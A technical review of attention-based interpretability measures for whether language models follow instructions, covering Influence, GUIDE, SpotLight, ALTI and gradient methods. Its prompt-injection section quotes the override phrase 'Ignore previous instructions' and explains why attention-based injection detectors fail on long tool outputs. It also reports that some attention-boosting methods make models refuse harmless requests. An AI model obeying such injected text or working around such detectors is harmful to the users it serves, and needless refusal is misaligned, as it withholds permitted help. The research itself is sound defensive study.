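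Influence is the only measure clearly above 0.5 on all three tasks, but it does very well only on the French summaries. On JSON, raw attention matches it, so following the weights through the layers didn't help there. The table has no margins of error, and differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

The correlation of 0.72 is surprisingly high for an AUC of 0.74. If the scores of correct and incorrect summaries followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would imply a correlation of only about 0.4 between a summary's score and whether it is correct. The paper reports a correlation with the probability of a correct output, so it probably averages over several summaries. Averaging the ten summaries of each text would be reasonable, but averaging over a whole length window would make the result hard to distinguish from an effect of length.

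### Length as a rival explanation

Rollout's AUC on the French summaries is 0.24, which becomes 0.76 if the sign of the score is reversed. Reversed rollout would rank the summaries slightly better than Influence does, and on JSON it would get 0.69, against 0.63 for Influence. By this statistic, rollout contains at least as much information about compliance as Influence on these two tasks, but higher rollout scores tend to go with lower compliance.

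Silva and colleagues attribute the rollout score's negative correlation with instruction following to text length. Longer texts raise the rollout score but make the model less likely to follow the instruction. They also lower Influence, so length could explain Influence's success too.

A simple example shows how far length alone could go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the texts are short and half are long, and that the model answers in French 50% of the time for short texts and 10% of the time for long ones. The average is 30%, close to Mistral's actual rate of 29.4%. Now take a score that is higher for short texts and contains no other information. Of the French summaries, 5/6 come from short texts, and of the others, 9/14 come from long ones. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

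$$\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{9}{14} + \frac12\left(\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{5}{14} + \frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{9}{14}\right) \approx 0.74$$

A score that is higher for long texts gets an AUC of 0.26. The AUCs reported for Influence and rollout are almost exactly what a score based only on length would get. This doesn't prove that Influence measures only length, but the AUCs are not evidence that it measures anything else.

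The obvious check would be to rank the outputs by prompt length in tokens and calculate the AUC, but the paper doesn't report this baseline. Its needle results fit the suspicion fairly well, since Mistral's success on that task was stable across lengths and its correlation with Influence was only 0.12. The AUC of 0.62 suggests that something else contributed, possibly the needle's position. The model found facts more easily near the beginning or end of a text, and position also affects Influence directly.

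A length-matched test would compare only outputs from texts of about the same length. The French summary data could support a rough version, in which the AUC is calculated within each 500-token window and then averaged. Length would explain nearly all of the effect if the average fell from 0.74 to about 0.5, but not if it stayed near 0.74. With 20 texts in each window the estimates would be noisy, so a new experiment could cut several hundred articles to exactly 1,000 tokens.

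An even better test would hold the article fixed and vary the wording of the instruction, keeping its position and number of tokens the same, to see whether wordings with higher Influence produce more French summaries. This is also closer to how Silva and colleagues suggest using the score, to compare ways of writing a prompt.

### GUIDE and the effect of capitals

The same paper introduces GUIDE, a method that makes a model attend more to words the user has marked. It adds a constant $\Delta$ to the attention logits of those words, the scores that go into the softmax. If a head gave these tokens a total weight of $a$, the new weight is

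$$a' = \frac{e^{\Delta}a}{e^{\Delta}a + 1 - a}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.13. With $\Delta = 5$ it becomes 0.75, which leaves a quarter of the head's attention for the article and everything else.

On Mistral-7B, GUIDE raised the share of summaries in French from 29.4% to 60.4%, with the best result at $\Delta = 2$. It also did better than fine-tuning on up to a million tokens of examples. In the needle test, marking the hidden fact raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% at a $\Delta$ of about 1. For JSON, a $\Delta$ of about 3 worked best, improving the match between the output's field names and the template by an average of 30%.

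To see whether GUIDE made summaries worse, Silva and colleagues compared French summaries written with and without it. They used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, to determine which of each pair was closer to a summary by the much larger Llama 3 70B. The GUIDE summary was closer 49% of the time at $\Delta = 2$, so quality hardly changed, but only 38.5% of the time at $\Delta = 5$. Above 5 the output was often nonsense. At $\Delta = 9$, for example, the model answered a request to summarize a paragraph about Paris by repeating "19th century".

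The replication on Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, with an even more abrupt breakdown (scores in per cent; a dash means that the paper gives no value):

| Gemma 2 2B | French summary | Needle | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified prompt | 43.4 | 65.2 | 14.4 |
| Instruction or fact in capitals | 40.8 | 76.6 | 21.1 |
| GUIDE, $\Delta = 0.5$ | 51.4 | 72.2 | – |
| GUIDE, $\Delta = 1$ | 57.1 | 77.5 | 19.0 |
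| GUIDE, $\Delta = 2$ | 59.8 | – | 24.1 |
| GUIDE, $\Delta = 3$ | – | – | 24.1 |
| GUIDE, $\Delta = 5$ | 0.2 | – | – |

These experiments hold the article fixed, which avoids the problem of length, and they support Influence less than the correlations do. Writing "Summarize in French" in capitals raises the instruction's Influence, but it did not notably improve compliance on Mistral and slightly reduced it on Gemma. Capitals did help Gemma with the needle and JSON tasks, so Influence would have correctly predicted the change on two of Gemma's three tasks, but not on French summarization, where it had looked best.

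Silva and colleagues suggest choosing $\Delta$ so that GUIDE raises Influence about as much as capitals would. They report that GUIDE typically affects the output more than capitals do, even when the Influence scores are similar. Two prompts with the same Influence can therefore have quite different chances of success, depending on which method raised it.

The breakdown at large $\Delta$ is another problem. More attention to the instruction means higher Influence, so the score should keep rising between $\Delta = 2$ and $\Delta = 5$, but on Gemma, French summaries almost vanished over that range. Influence might predict compliance only at the levels of attention that occur naturally.

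### Other ways of boosting attention

Several other methods that boost attention to instructions provide evidence from more models and tasks. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents InstABoost, which adds the same constant as GUIDE in every head and layer. Across 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, InstABoost matched or outperformed plain instructions, other ways of boosting attention and methods that edit hidden states directly.

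They also offer a theory of why boosting works. It treats the prompt as a set of rules competing to determine the next step, some from the instruction and the rest from the other text. If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, a boost of $B$ multiplies the strength that the competitors need to override the instruction by

$$\frac{m\,e^{B} + k}{m + k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and $B = 2$, this factor is 1.6. With 99 competing rules it is 1.06, so the same boost should help less if a longer article supplies more of them. The theory also predicts that a large $B$ does damage, because some of the competing rules are details the model needs for the task. Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained to apply logical rules, and a larger $B$ did make the instruction harder to override. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely fell, from 99.6%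 to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$. Summarizing an article is a far less tidy task than applying logical rules, so the theory is more a guide to what to expect than an account of what happens inside Mistral.

SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), boosts attention to the instruction only in heads where its share is below a target set by the user. In those heads, it adds the logarithm of the target divided by the current share to the instruction tokens' attention logits. With a target of 0.1, a share of 0.02 rises to about 0.093, and a share of 0.15 stays the same.

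Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight with this target on seven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. SpotLight raised the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share rose from 45% to 54%. PASTA, an older method that steers only selected heads, changed this share by −3 to +3 points. Attention to instructions therefore affects compliance in models much larger than Mistral-7B.

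More attention is not always better, however. On IFEval, raising SpotLight's target made little difference. On a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, a higher target made models refuse more of both. With PASTA, two models refused every harmless request. *The Safety Operator*, a 2026 paper on adjusting the strength of safety instructions, notes that none of these methods can weaken an instruction below its normal level, which would be needed to reduce needless refusals.

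The location of the extra attention also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting attention to the instruction in all the heads of one layer, or in a single head of one layer, often gave worse results than no boost. Boosting one head position across all layers helped, and boosting every head in every layer helped most. Influence rises with attention to the instruction in any layer, so some of the harmful boosts would still raise the influence score.

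Boosting attention to an instruction is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does. It shows that extra attention can produce compliance, but not that a lack of attention caused the original failure, because the boost may compensate for some other problem. If Mistral writes in English because the English article pushes strongly towards English words, strengthening the instruction will help even if the model's attention to it was normal.

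### Attention to constraints in reasoning models

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This often improves answers to hard problems, but in *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that it can make models worse at following simple instructions. When they told Llama 3 8B to reason step by step, its accuracy on the IFEval benchmark fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. By their count, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval with reasoning than without.

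To look for a cause, they had GPT-4o pick out the parts of each prompt that stated a constraint, such as "no commas". They then measured the average attention per constraint token, over all heads and layers, while the model wrote its answer. Attention was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average drop was larger for prompts where reasoning had hurt compliance than for those where it had helped, particularly in the early and middle layers.

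Some of the drop is automatic, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning take a share of each head's attention. If attention were uniform, a constraint token would get 1/300 of it in a 300-token context and 1/800 after 500 tokens of reasoning, even if the model handled the constraint in the same way. The measure does not correct for this. Comparing helped and hurt prompts is more informative, since both include reasoning, and Li and colleagues found no meaningful relation between reasoning length and compliance.

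Answer length could still affect the score. One common failure they describe is exceeding a word limit. An overlong answer adds tokens to the context, which lowers the average attention to the constraint, so in these cases the failure would cause the low score.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using a different definition of failure. They took problems that a model had already solved and added constraints that its solution already satisfied, such as the number of sentences it contained. These constraints should not have lowered performance, but Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved only 86.5% of the mathematics problems again. When they instead paraphrased the problems to match the length of the constrained versions, the model solved 92.7%. Extra length therefore explains about half of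 this model's losses, and a smaller share for most of the other models they checked.

In seven models, attention to the constraints was higher when the model got the mathematics wrong than when its solution was right. To measure this, Qi and colleagues took the smallest set of tokens that received half of each head's attention. They calculated the constraints' share of this set and divided it by their share of the whole context, then averaged the result over the heads of the last four layers. The gap between wrong and right solutions widened towards the end of the response.

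The division corrects for length but can overcorrect. If the context doubles and the constraints keep the same share of the most-attended tokens, their score doubles. This could explain part of the gap if the failed solutions were longer. Difficulty with a calculation might also cause the model to attend more to the constraints.

Li and colleagues counted broken constraints as failures, while Qi and colleagues counted wrong answers, so the two findings are compatible. A model can satisfy a constraint and still get the problem wrong. In a test with required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. A score that is higher when models follow constraints may therefore also be higher when their answers are wrong.

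*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) examined the reasoning text of two model families, Qwen3 and Hunyuan, and found almost no correlation between the reasoning's relevance to the constraints and whether the final answer satisfied them. Built-in reasoning helped with constraints that required planning, such as counts over the whole text, and hurt with exact local ones, where a single stray token is enough to fail. Length accounted for much of the harm to local constraints, but some failures remained when the study compared responses of matched length.

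### Fading instructions in long dialogues

In a chat, the developer's instructions usually stand in a system prompt at the very beginning, and every exchange adds text after them. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) describes how attention to the system prompt decays and proposes a correction called split-softmax. If a head gives the system prompt a total weight of $\pi$, the method replaces it with

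$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1$$

and scales the other weights down so that they still sum to one. With $k = 0.5$, a weight of 0.02 rises sevenfold to 0.14, while a weight of 0.5 rises only to 0.71. The correction is thus strongest where attention has faded most.

Venkateswaran and Contractor used 300 five-turn conversations to measure SpotLight's effect on compliance. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, SpotLight reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%.

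They also tried repeating the instructions at every turn, without changing the attention weights. Accuracy fell by only about 5%, compared with about 20% when the instructions appeared once at the start. Repetition makes the conversation slightly longer, so total length can't fully explain the drop. The distance from the instructions, or their share of the context, seems to matter more. A dialogue also contains the model's own earlier replies, and if one breaks an instruction, later replies may copy it. Attention to the system prompt would fall over the same turns even if that fall didn't cause the errors.

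### Detecting prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in the data a model is processing, such as "Ignore previous instructions and print 'hacked'" in an email. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) found that these attacks shift the last token's attention away from the user's instruction in certain heads, which it called the distraction effect. Across several types of attack, the more often a type succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received.

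Their detector first finds the heads that show the effect most reliably. It runs the model on 30 ordinary sentences and on the same sentences with an attack added. Let $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ be the mean and standard deviation of a head's attention to the instruction on the ordinary sentences, and $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ those on the attacked ones. The detector keeps the heads for which

$$(\mu_N - 4\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + 4\sigma_A) > 0$$

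The "focus score" is the average attention to the instruction in these heads, and a low score is taken as a sign of an attack. Across two benchmarks and five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the score detected attacks with an AUC between 0.97 and 1.00.

The choice of heads made a large difference. In Llama 3 8B, the rule selected about 0.3% of the heads and gave an AUC of 0.986 on one benchmark, compared with 0.821 when averaging over all heads. Rollout and Influence both combine all the heads in a layer, so they may obscure the few that respond most clearly to an instruction.

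An AUC near 1 here means something different from the 0.74 for Influence. It measures how well the score separates prompts that contain an attack from those that don't, rather than whether the model obeyed the original instruction. The final position may attend to an injected command that the model then ignores. Comparing attention with the success of each type of attack comes closer to testing compliance, but that comparison covers only a handful of types.

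Hung and colleagues found that the focus score fell slowly as they made the data longer, and concluded that length hardly mattered. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, later tested the detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as a simulated bank account and the attack is hidden in what a tool returns. The detector performed close to chance for most model families. They attribute this to the tools' long, structured outputs, which break the link between low attention to the instruction and the presence of an attack.

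Setting a new threshold for long prompts would not have helped. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value near 0.5 means that the focus scores of attacked and harmless prompts overlap almost completely. Kawasaki and Lee got better results with a classifier that weights each head separately, but only when its training data came from the same kind of task. It still transferred poorly to AgentDojo. Their AgentDojo sample was small, with 25 cases from one set of tasks and 26 from another, but the difference from 0.97 or more is too large to dismiss.

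### Prediction and explanation

For some purposes, the score only needs to predict whether the model follows the instruction. Someone who uses Mistral-7B to summarize a thousand articles could check the summaries with the lowest Influence by hand, and would catch more English ones than by checking at random. This would work even if the score tracked only the length of the article, although counting tokens would then work just as well without computing Influence. The AgentDojo result suggests that such a filter needs retesting whenever the prompts change.

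Explaining a particular failure is harder. Silva and colleagues sampled ten summaries of each text from the same prompt. If the score comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, all ten have the same Influence. Influence then cannot explain why some are in French and others in English, however well it correlates with compliance across texts. At most, it could help explain why French was more or less likely for that text. Even that would require changes in the score at a fixed length to go with changes in compliance, and for "Summarize in French", capitals raised the score without a corresponding change in compliance.

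## Following the vectors as well as the weights

An attention weight determines how much of a token's value vector a head takes up, but a small share of a long vector can outweigh a large share of a short one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the final position attends to only two tokens of "Summarize in French.":

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed vector | Weight × length |
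|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "French" | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The full stop receives four times as much attention weight as "French", but the vector that "French" contributes to the final position is five times as long as the full stop's. Attention sinks can easily cause such reversals because their value vectors are short.

### Norm-based analysis

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using the last column as the measure. Through a given head, position $j$ contributes the vector $a_{ij}v_jW_O$ to position $i$, and its norm is

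$$\lVert a_{ij}\,v_j W_O\rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O\rVert$$

The analysis was meant to explain why heads in the encoder BERT often give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, even though changing these weights hardly affects the model's predictions. In 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the marker's transformed vectors tended to be short where its attention weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. When the text contains nothing useful to a head, the head can therefore attend to the marker and add almost nothing.

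Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). If decoders behave the same way, "in" will contribute less than "French" even when a head attends equally to both.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the method to the rest of the attention block. The residual connection only adds another vector to the sum. Normalisation is harder because it divides the sum by a number that depends on all the terms. They take this number from the actual run and divide each term by it. The resulting vectors add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a constant.

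This let them calculate how much of each new hidden state comes from other positions. They took the length of everything that arrives from elsewhere, and divided it by the sum of that length and the length of what the position keeps of its own. The averages, in per cent, depend heavily on what the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
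| Attention weights and vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout's assumption, shown in the third row, overstates the mixing by a factor of more than two. In BERT-base the full measure also ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no single constant would describe every position and layer. These averages don't carry over to modern decoders either, where Silva and colleagues found hidden states about 100 times longer than the attention update. Unlike these decoders, BERT normalises the sum itself after each block, which stops it from growing.

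The decomposition is exact only for a single run, because it treats the attention weights and the normalising number as fixed. Both would change if the user deleted "French", so a contribution of 20% does not mean that deleting the word would move the hidden state by 20%.

### ALTI

Norms also don't measure direction. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and three vectors are added at the final position: $(3, 0)$ from its own earlier state, $(1, 2)$ from "French" and $(0, -2)$ from a token of the article. Their sum is $(4, 0)$. The norm-based measure gives "French" 31% of the credit and the article token 28%, although their contributions mostly cancel out.

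ALTI, a 2022 method whose name stands for Aggregation of Layer-Wise Token-to-Token Interactions, instead scores each vector by how close it comes to the sum. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, give the rule for a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$ as

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

$$c_j = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_{k}\mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

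where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. A vector gains credit in each coordinate where it moves towards the sum, and loses credit where it points the other way or overshoots. In the example, $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is 4. The earlier state is at a distance of 1 from the sum, so its proximity is 3. "French" is at a distance of 5 and the article token at 6, so both get zero.

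ALTI correctly gives the article token zero, since it only cancelled part of what "French" added. But "French" also supplied a quarter of the first coordinate, and the rule discards that too.

This could matter a great deal in a large decoder. If an attention update is at right angles to a hidden state 100 times as long, and both have several thousand coordinates varying randomly around zero, influence gives the update about 1% of the credit. ALTI would usually give it less than 0.1%, and often nothing, because about half of its coordinates have the opposite sign to the sum's. An instruction that adds something new to the hidden state may produce an update much like this one.

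ALTI follows information through several layers by putting each layer's shares $c_{ij}$ into a matrix and multiplying the matrices, as rollout does with attention weights. The product $M^{\ell}$ gives each input token's share in every hidden state after layer $\ell$.

### Contributions to a particular word

Neither norms nor ALTI can distinguish a push towards French words from a push towards English ones. For that, one has to project the contributions onto the logits, as Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, do. The final hidden state is a sum, so the logit of a word is also a sum. If $z_{nj}^{\ell}$ is what position $j$ adds to the final position through attention in layer $\ell$, $m^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward block there and $w$ is the word's column in the unembedding matrix, then

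$$\mathrm{logit}_w = h_n^{0}\cdot w + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j \le n} z_{nj}^{\ell}\cdot w + \sum_{\ell} m^{\ell}\cdot w$$

leaving the last normalisation aside. In the two-coordinate example, if French words lie along the first coordinate, "French" contributes 1 to a total of 4. The cancelled second coordinate has no effect on the result.

Their simpler measure, Logit, credits each attention term to the token at position $j$, as if that position still held only its own word. ALTI-Logit divides the term among the input tokens that the position has absorbed:

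$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j \le n}\big(z_{nj}^{\ell}\cdot w\big)\,M_{js}^{\ell-1}$$

In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first hidden state and a quarter of the second, so its score is $10 \times \tfrac12 + 4 \times \tfrac14 = 6$. For the French summary, one would subtract a token's score for "The" from its score for "Le". A positive result would mean the token pushed the model towards French.

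Ferrando and colleagues tested the measures on sentences where grammar determines the next word. After "the report on the senators", for example, the verb has to agree with "report". They checked how highly each measure ranked the relevant word, in GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Logit and ALTI-Logit ranked it higher than gradients did, and higher than a method that deletes each token in turn. ALTI-Logit did better than Logit when the relevant word was far from the verb.

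They also compared GPT-2 XL's correct and incorrect predictions. When the relevant word contributed little to the difference between the two logits, the model was considerably more likely to predict the wrong form. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to addressing compliance. But some relation between the contributions and the predictions is to be expected, because the contributions are parts of the logits that decide the prediction.

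The improvement from each refinement is easier to measure in translation. Ferrando and colleagues used attention from English words to German ones to identify which words translate each other, and compared the results with human alignments. The error rate was 48.6% with attention weights, 41.4% with vector norms and 26.0% with contributions to the logit.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mistake in the 2023 test of subject–verb agreement, which treated the first subject in a sentence as the relevant one even when the verb belonged to another. The paper provides a corrected set of 29,000 sentences and adapts ALTI-Logit to Llama models. The table gives the average of one divided by the relevant subject's rank, which is 1 if that subject always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The AttnLRP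 method passes credit backwards through every block.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The correction raised ALTI-Logit's result on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, but the method did much worse on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the beginning-of-text marker. A measure that works on one family of models evidently must be tested again on another. The test also assumes that a model that gets the verb right has relied on the subject rather than on some other clue.

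### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita look for the paths that information takes to the output, instead of giving each token a total. Their method treats the hidden states as points in a network and the attention heads, feed-forward blocks and residual connections as links between them. It starts from the last hidden state at the final position, scores each incoming link by its ALTI share and keeps those above a threshold. It then does the same for every point that a kept link leads back to, until it reaches the input.

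In GPT-2 small, the routes included the heads that earlier researchers had found by activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another. One test task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes also included heads that appear to be useful for almost any sentence. To remove these, Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences in which all three names are different. The same approach could compare "Summarize in French" with "Summarize in German" to separate the heads that carry the language from those involved in any summary.

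The method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the name task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. It also needs no matched pairs of prompts. However, *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models that used both approaches, notes that information flow routes tend to find larger circuits with more generic components.

The threshold creates a problem for instructions several words long. If 20 instruction tokens each supply 0.9% of the final hidden state in some layer, each through a single head, they supply 18% together, but a 1% threshold removes all these links. A lower threshold would keep them, along with many links from the article.

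### A score for attention heads

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combined ALTI with projection onto the logits to score heads instead of tokens. They built the score for a DeBERTa classifier, a 12-layer encoder that labels prompts as injections or as benign. For head $k$ in layer $\ell$, it is

$$S_{\ell,k} = \Delta_{\ell,k}\; C_{\ell,k}\; \alpha_{\ell}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the projection of the head's output onto the difference between the two labels' output weights, so a positive value means the head pushes towards "injection". $C$ is the head's ALTI share within its layer, and $\alpha$ is the layer's share of what all the attention layers contribute to the residual stream.

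Because of the multiplication, the scores no longer add up to the logit, and they can rank heads differently from the heads' direct effects on it. If one head adds 2 to the logit difference and has a share of 0.1, and another in the same layer adds 0.5 and has a share of 0.5, the second gets the higher score (0.25 versus 0.2). $\Delta$ already reflects the size of a head's output, and the share counts that size again.

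Bouger and colleagues applied the score to 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. In the false alarms, one head in the last layer pushed towards "injection" with an average score of 0.13, compared with 0.03 in the attacks the classifier detected. The totals for correct and incorrect predictions also diverged most sharply in the last layers. These differences might help a developer decide where to look for the cause of an error.

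To test the score, they removed the six highest-ranked heads for correctly detected attacks and, separately, the six for correctly accepted benign prompts. They repeated this with heads ranked by projection alone and by share alone. F1, which combines the proportion of attacks caught with the proportion of alarms that are correct, was about 0.912 before any removal. A negative number in the last column means the classifier improved.

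| Heads ranked for | Ranked by | Drop in F1 | Detected attacks lost | Accepted benign prompts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Combined score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| | Projection alone | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| | Share alone | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Accepted benign prompts | Combined score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| | Projection alone | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
| | Share alone | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

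The combined score did best for attacks, but for benign prompts projection alone caused a larger drop. More seriously, removing the six heads with the highest combined scores in the second half of the table caused only 9 false alarms among more than 20,000 benign prompts that the classifier had accepted. It should have caused many if those heads were responsible for accepting benign prompts. Removing them also made the classifier miss 138 attacks it had previously detected, so nearly all the damage was to attack detection.

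Bouger and colleagues conclude that the score captures "components with a measurable causal role". Removing six heads did make the classifier slightly worse, but they did not remove six random heads for comparison, so removing any six heads could cause the same drop. They suggest that the effect is small because other parts of the network compensate. Such self-repair is possible, but a drop of 0.014 would then be weak evidence that these particular heads are important.

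The paper acknowledges another limitation, which is that the projection compares every layer's output with a direction the classifier uses only at the end. An early head may affect the decision mainly by supplying information that later layers process, and its direct projection could then be small or even have the wrong sign.

### Feed-forward blocks

Feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters in each layer of models such as BERT and GPT-2, and most of these measures account for them poorly. Suppose a head in layer 10 moves information from "French" to the final position, and the feed-forward block in layer 11 uses it to raise the logit of "Le" by 5. ALTI-Logit attributes the 5 to that block and none of it to "French". Information flow routes can continue back through the block, but they treat it as a single link and do not show which token's information it used. The head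 score of Bouger and colleagues omits these blocks.

The difficulty is the nonlinear function in the middle of the block. A matrix can act on each token's contribution separately, and the results still add up. With a nonlinear function $g$, in general they do not:

$$g(u_1 + u_2) \neq g(u_1) + g(u_2)$$

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divide the output with integrated gradients. This technique raises all the inputs together from zero to their actual values and averages how sensitive the output is to each along the way. Since each neuron applies $g$ to a sum $s$ of contributions $u_j$, and $g(0) = 0$, the result simplifies to

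$$\text{credit}_j = u_j \int_0^1 g'(ts)\,dt = u_j\,\frac{g(s)}{s}$$

Every token's contribution to that neuron is therefore multiplied by the same factor. The scaled contributions add up to the neuron's output, and the block's second matrix can then act on each one separately.

The rule is consistent, but it doesn't predict how the output would change if a token were removed. Suppose $g$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and a neuron receives 3 from "French" and −2 from the article. Its output is 1, and the rule assigns 3 to "French" and −2 to the article. Without "French", the output would fall only to 0, a change of 1. If the article contributed −4 instead, the output would be 0 and "French" would get no credit, even though it brought the neuron close to activating.

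Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to 11 encoders and two small generative models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 125 million. They compared the map of contributions between tokens before and after each feed-forward network, and measured the change as one minus the rank correlation. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, but was much larger in some layers. The networks often strengthened links between the pieces of a word or between the words of a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation around the networks then partly undid these changes.

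A map of where information comes from can therefore leave out the feed-forward blocks and still be useful. The omission matters more when predicting which word the model will write, because a block can leave every token's share unchanged and still turn the whole vector towards French. The logits can then change a lot even though the map barely changes. Llama and Mistral models also use a gated version of the block, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input, so the formula above would need to be extended to cover them.

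*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids the algebra by using Value Zeroing. This method sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer, reruns the whole layer, including the feed-forward block, and measures how far the other tokens' hidden states move. It captures the nonlinear effect directly, but only one layer at a time, and it requires a separate calculation for each token.

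### Use on instructions

Almost all of this evidence comes from grammar, translation and ordinary text. Ferrando and Voita used the largest model in these studies, Llama 2-7B, and traced how information flowed through it as it processed 1,000 sentences from the web. They found that the pattern depended strongly on the current token's part of speech, but the sentences were not requests. The ALTI-Logit tests also used generative models, on the task of choosing between two forms of a word. Bouger and colleagues' classifier takes instructions as input but does not carry them out.

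None of these studies scored the instruction tokens in a generative model and checked whether higher scores were associated with compliance. Influence has been tested this way, despite its problems with text length, but the measures that also account for what each token transmits have not.

The test would be straightforward in principle with ALTI-Logit. One could take articles of equal length, compute the instruction's contribution to "Le" minus "The" at the first word of each summary, and check whether it was larger when the summary was in French. A low contribution would be ambiguous, because the instruction might have failed to reach the final position, or it might have reached it and acted through a feed-forward block.

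The calculation is also much larger than for attention weights. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has about 2 million pairs of positions in which one can attend to the other. For each pair in each layer, rollout needs one number, while ALTI needs a vector. With 4,096 coordinates per vector, ALTI needs about 8 billion numbers per layer. A program can process them in batches instead of storing them all, and information flow routes can skip the positions that no surviving link reaches. For long articles, though, people may still choose a measure based on how much computation it requires.

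## Gradients, relevance propagation and attribution graphs

Rollout, Influence and ALTI-Logit divide up a calculation the model has already done, whereas a gradient measures how fast the output would change if some part of the input changed slightly. Let $z$ be the gap between the logits of "Le" and "The" at the first word of the summary, and let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, the vector the model looks up for it. The gradient $\partial z/\partial x_i$ gives, for each coordinate of the embedding, the change in $z$ per unit change in that coordinate.

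The gradient covers every route from "French" to the output, including those through the feed-forward blocks and the word's effect on the attention weights, which the other measures treat as fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train models, computes the gradient for all tokens and layers in one pass from the output back to the input. This pass takes about as many operations as running the model forwards once, whereas deleting each token of a 2,000-token prompt in turn takes 2,000 forward runs.

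### Gradient times input

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, a 2024 paper, gives two ways of turning the gradient into one number per token. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how far $z$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming a constant slope. Unlike the norm, it has a sign, so it can distinguish a push towards French from a push towards English.

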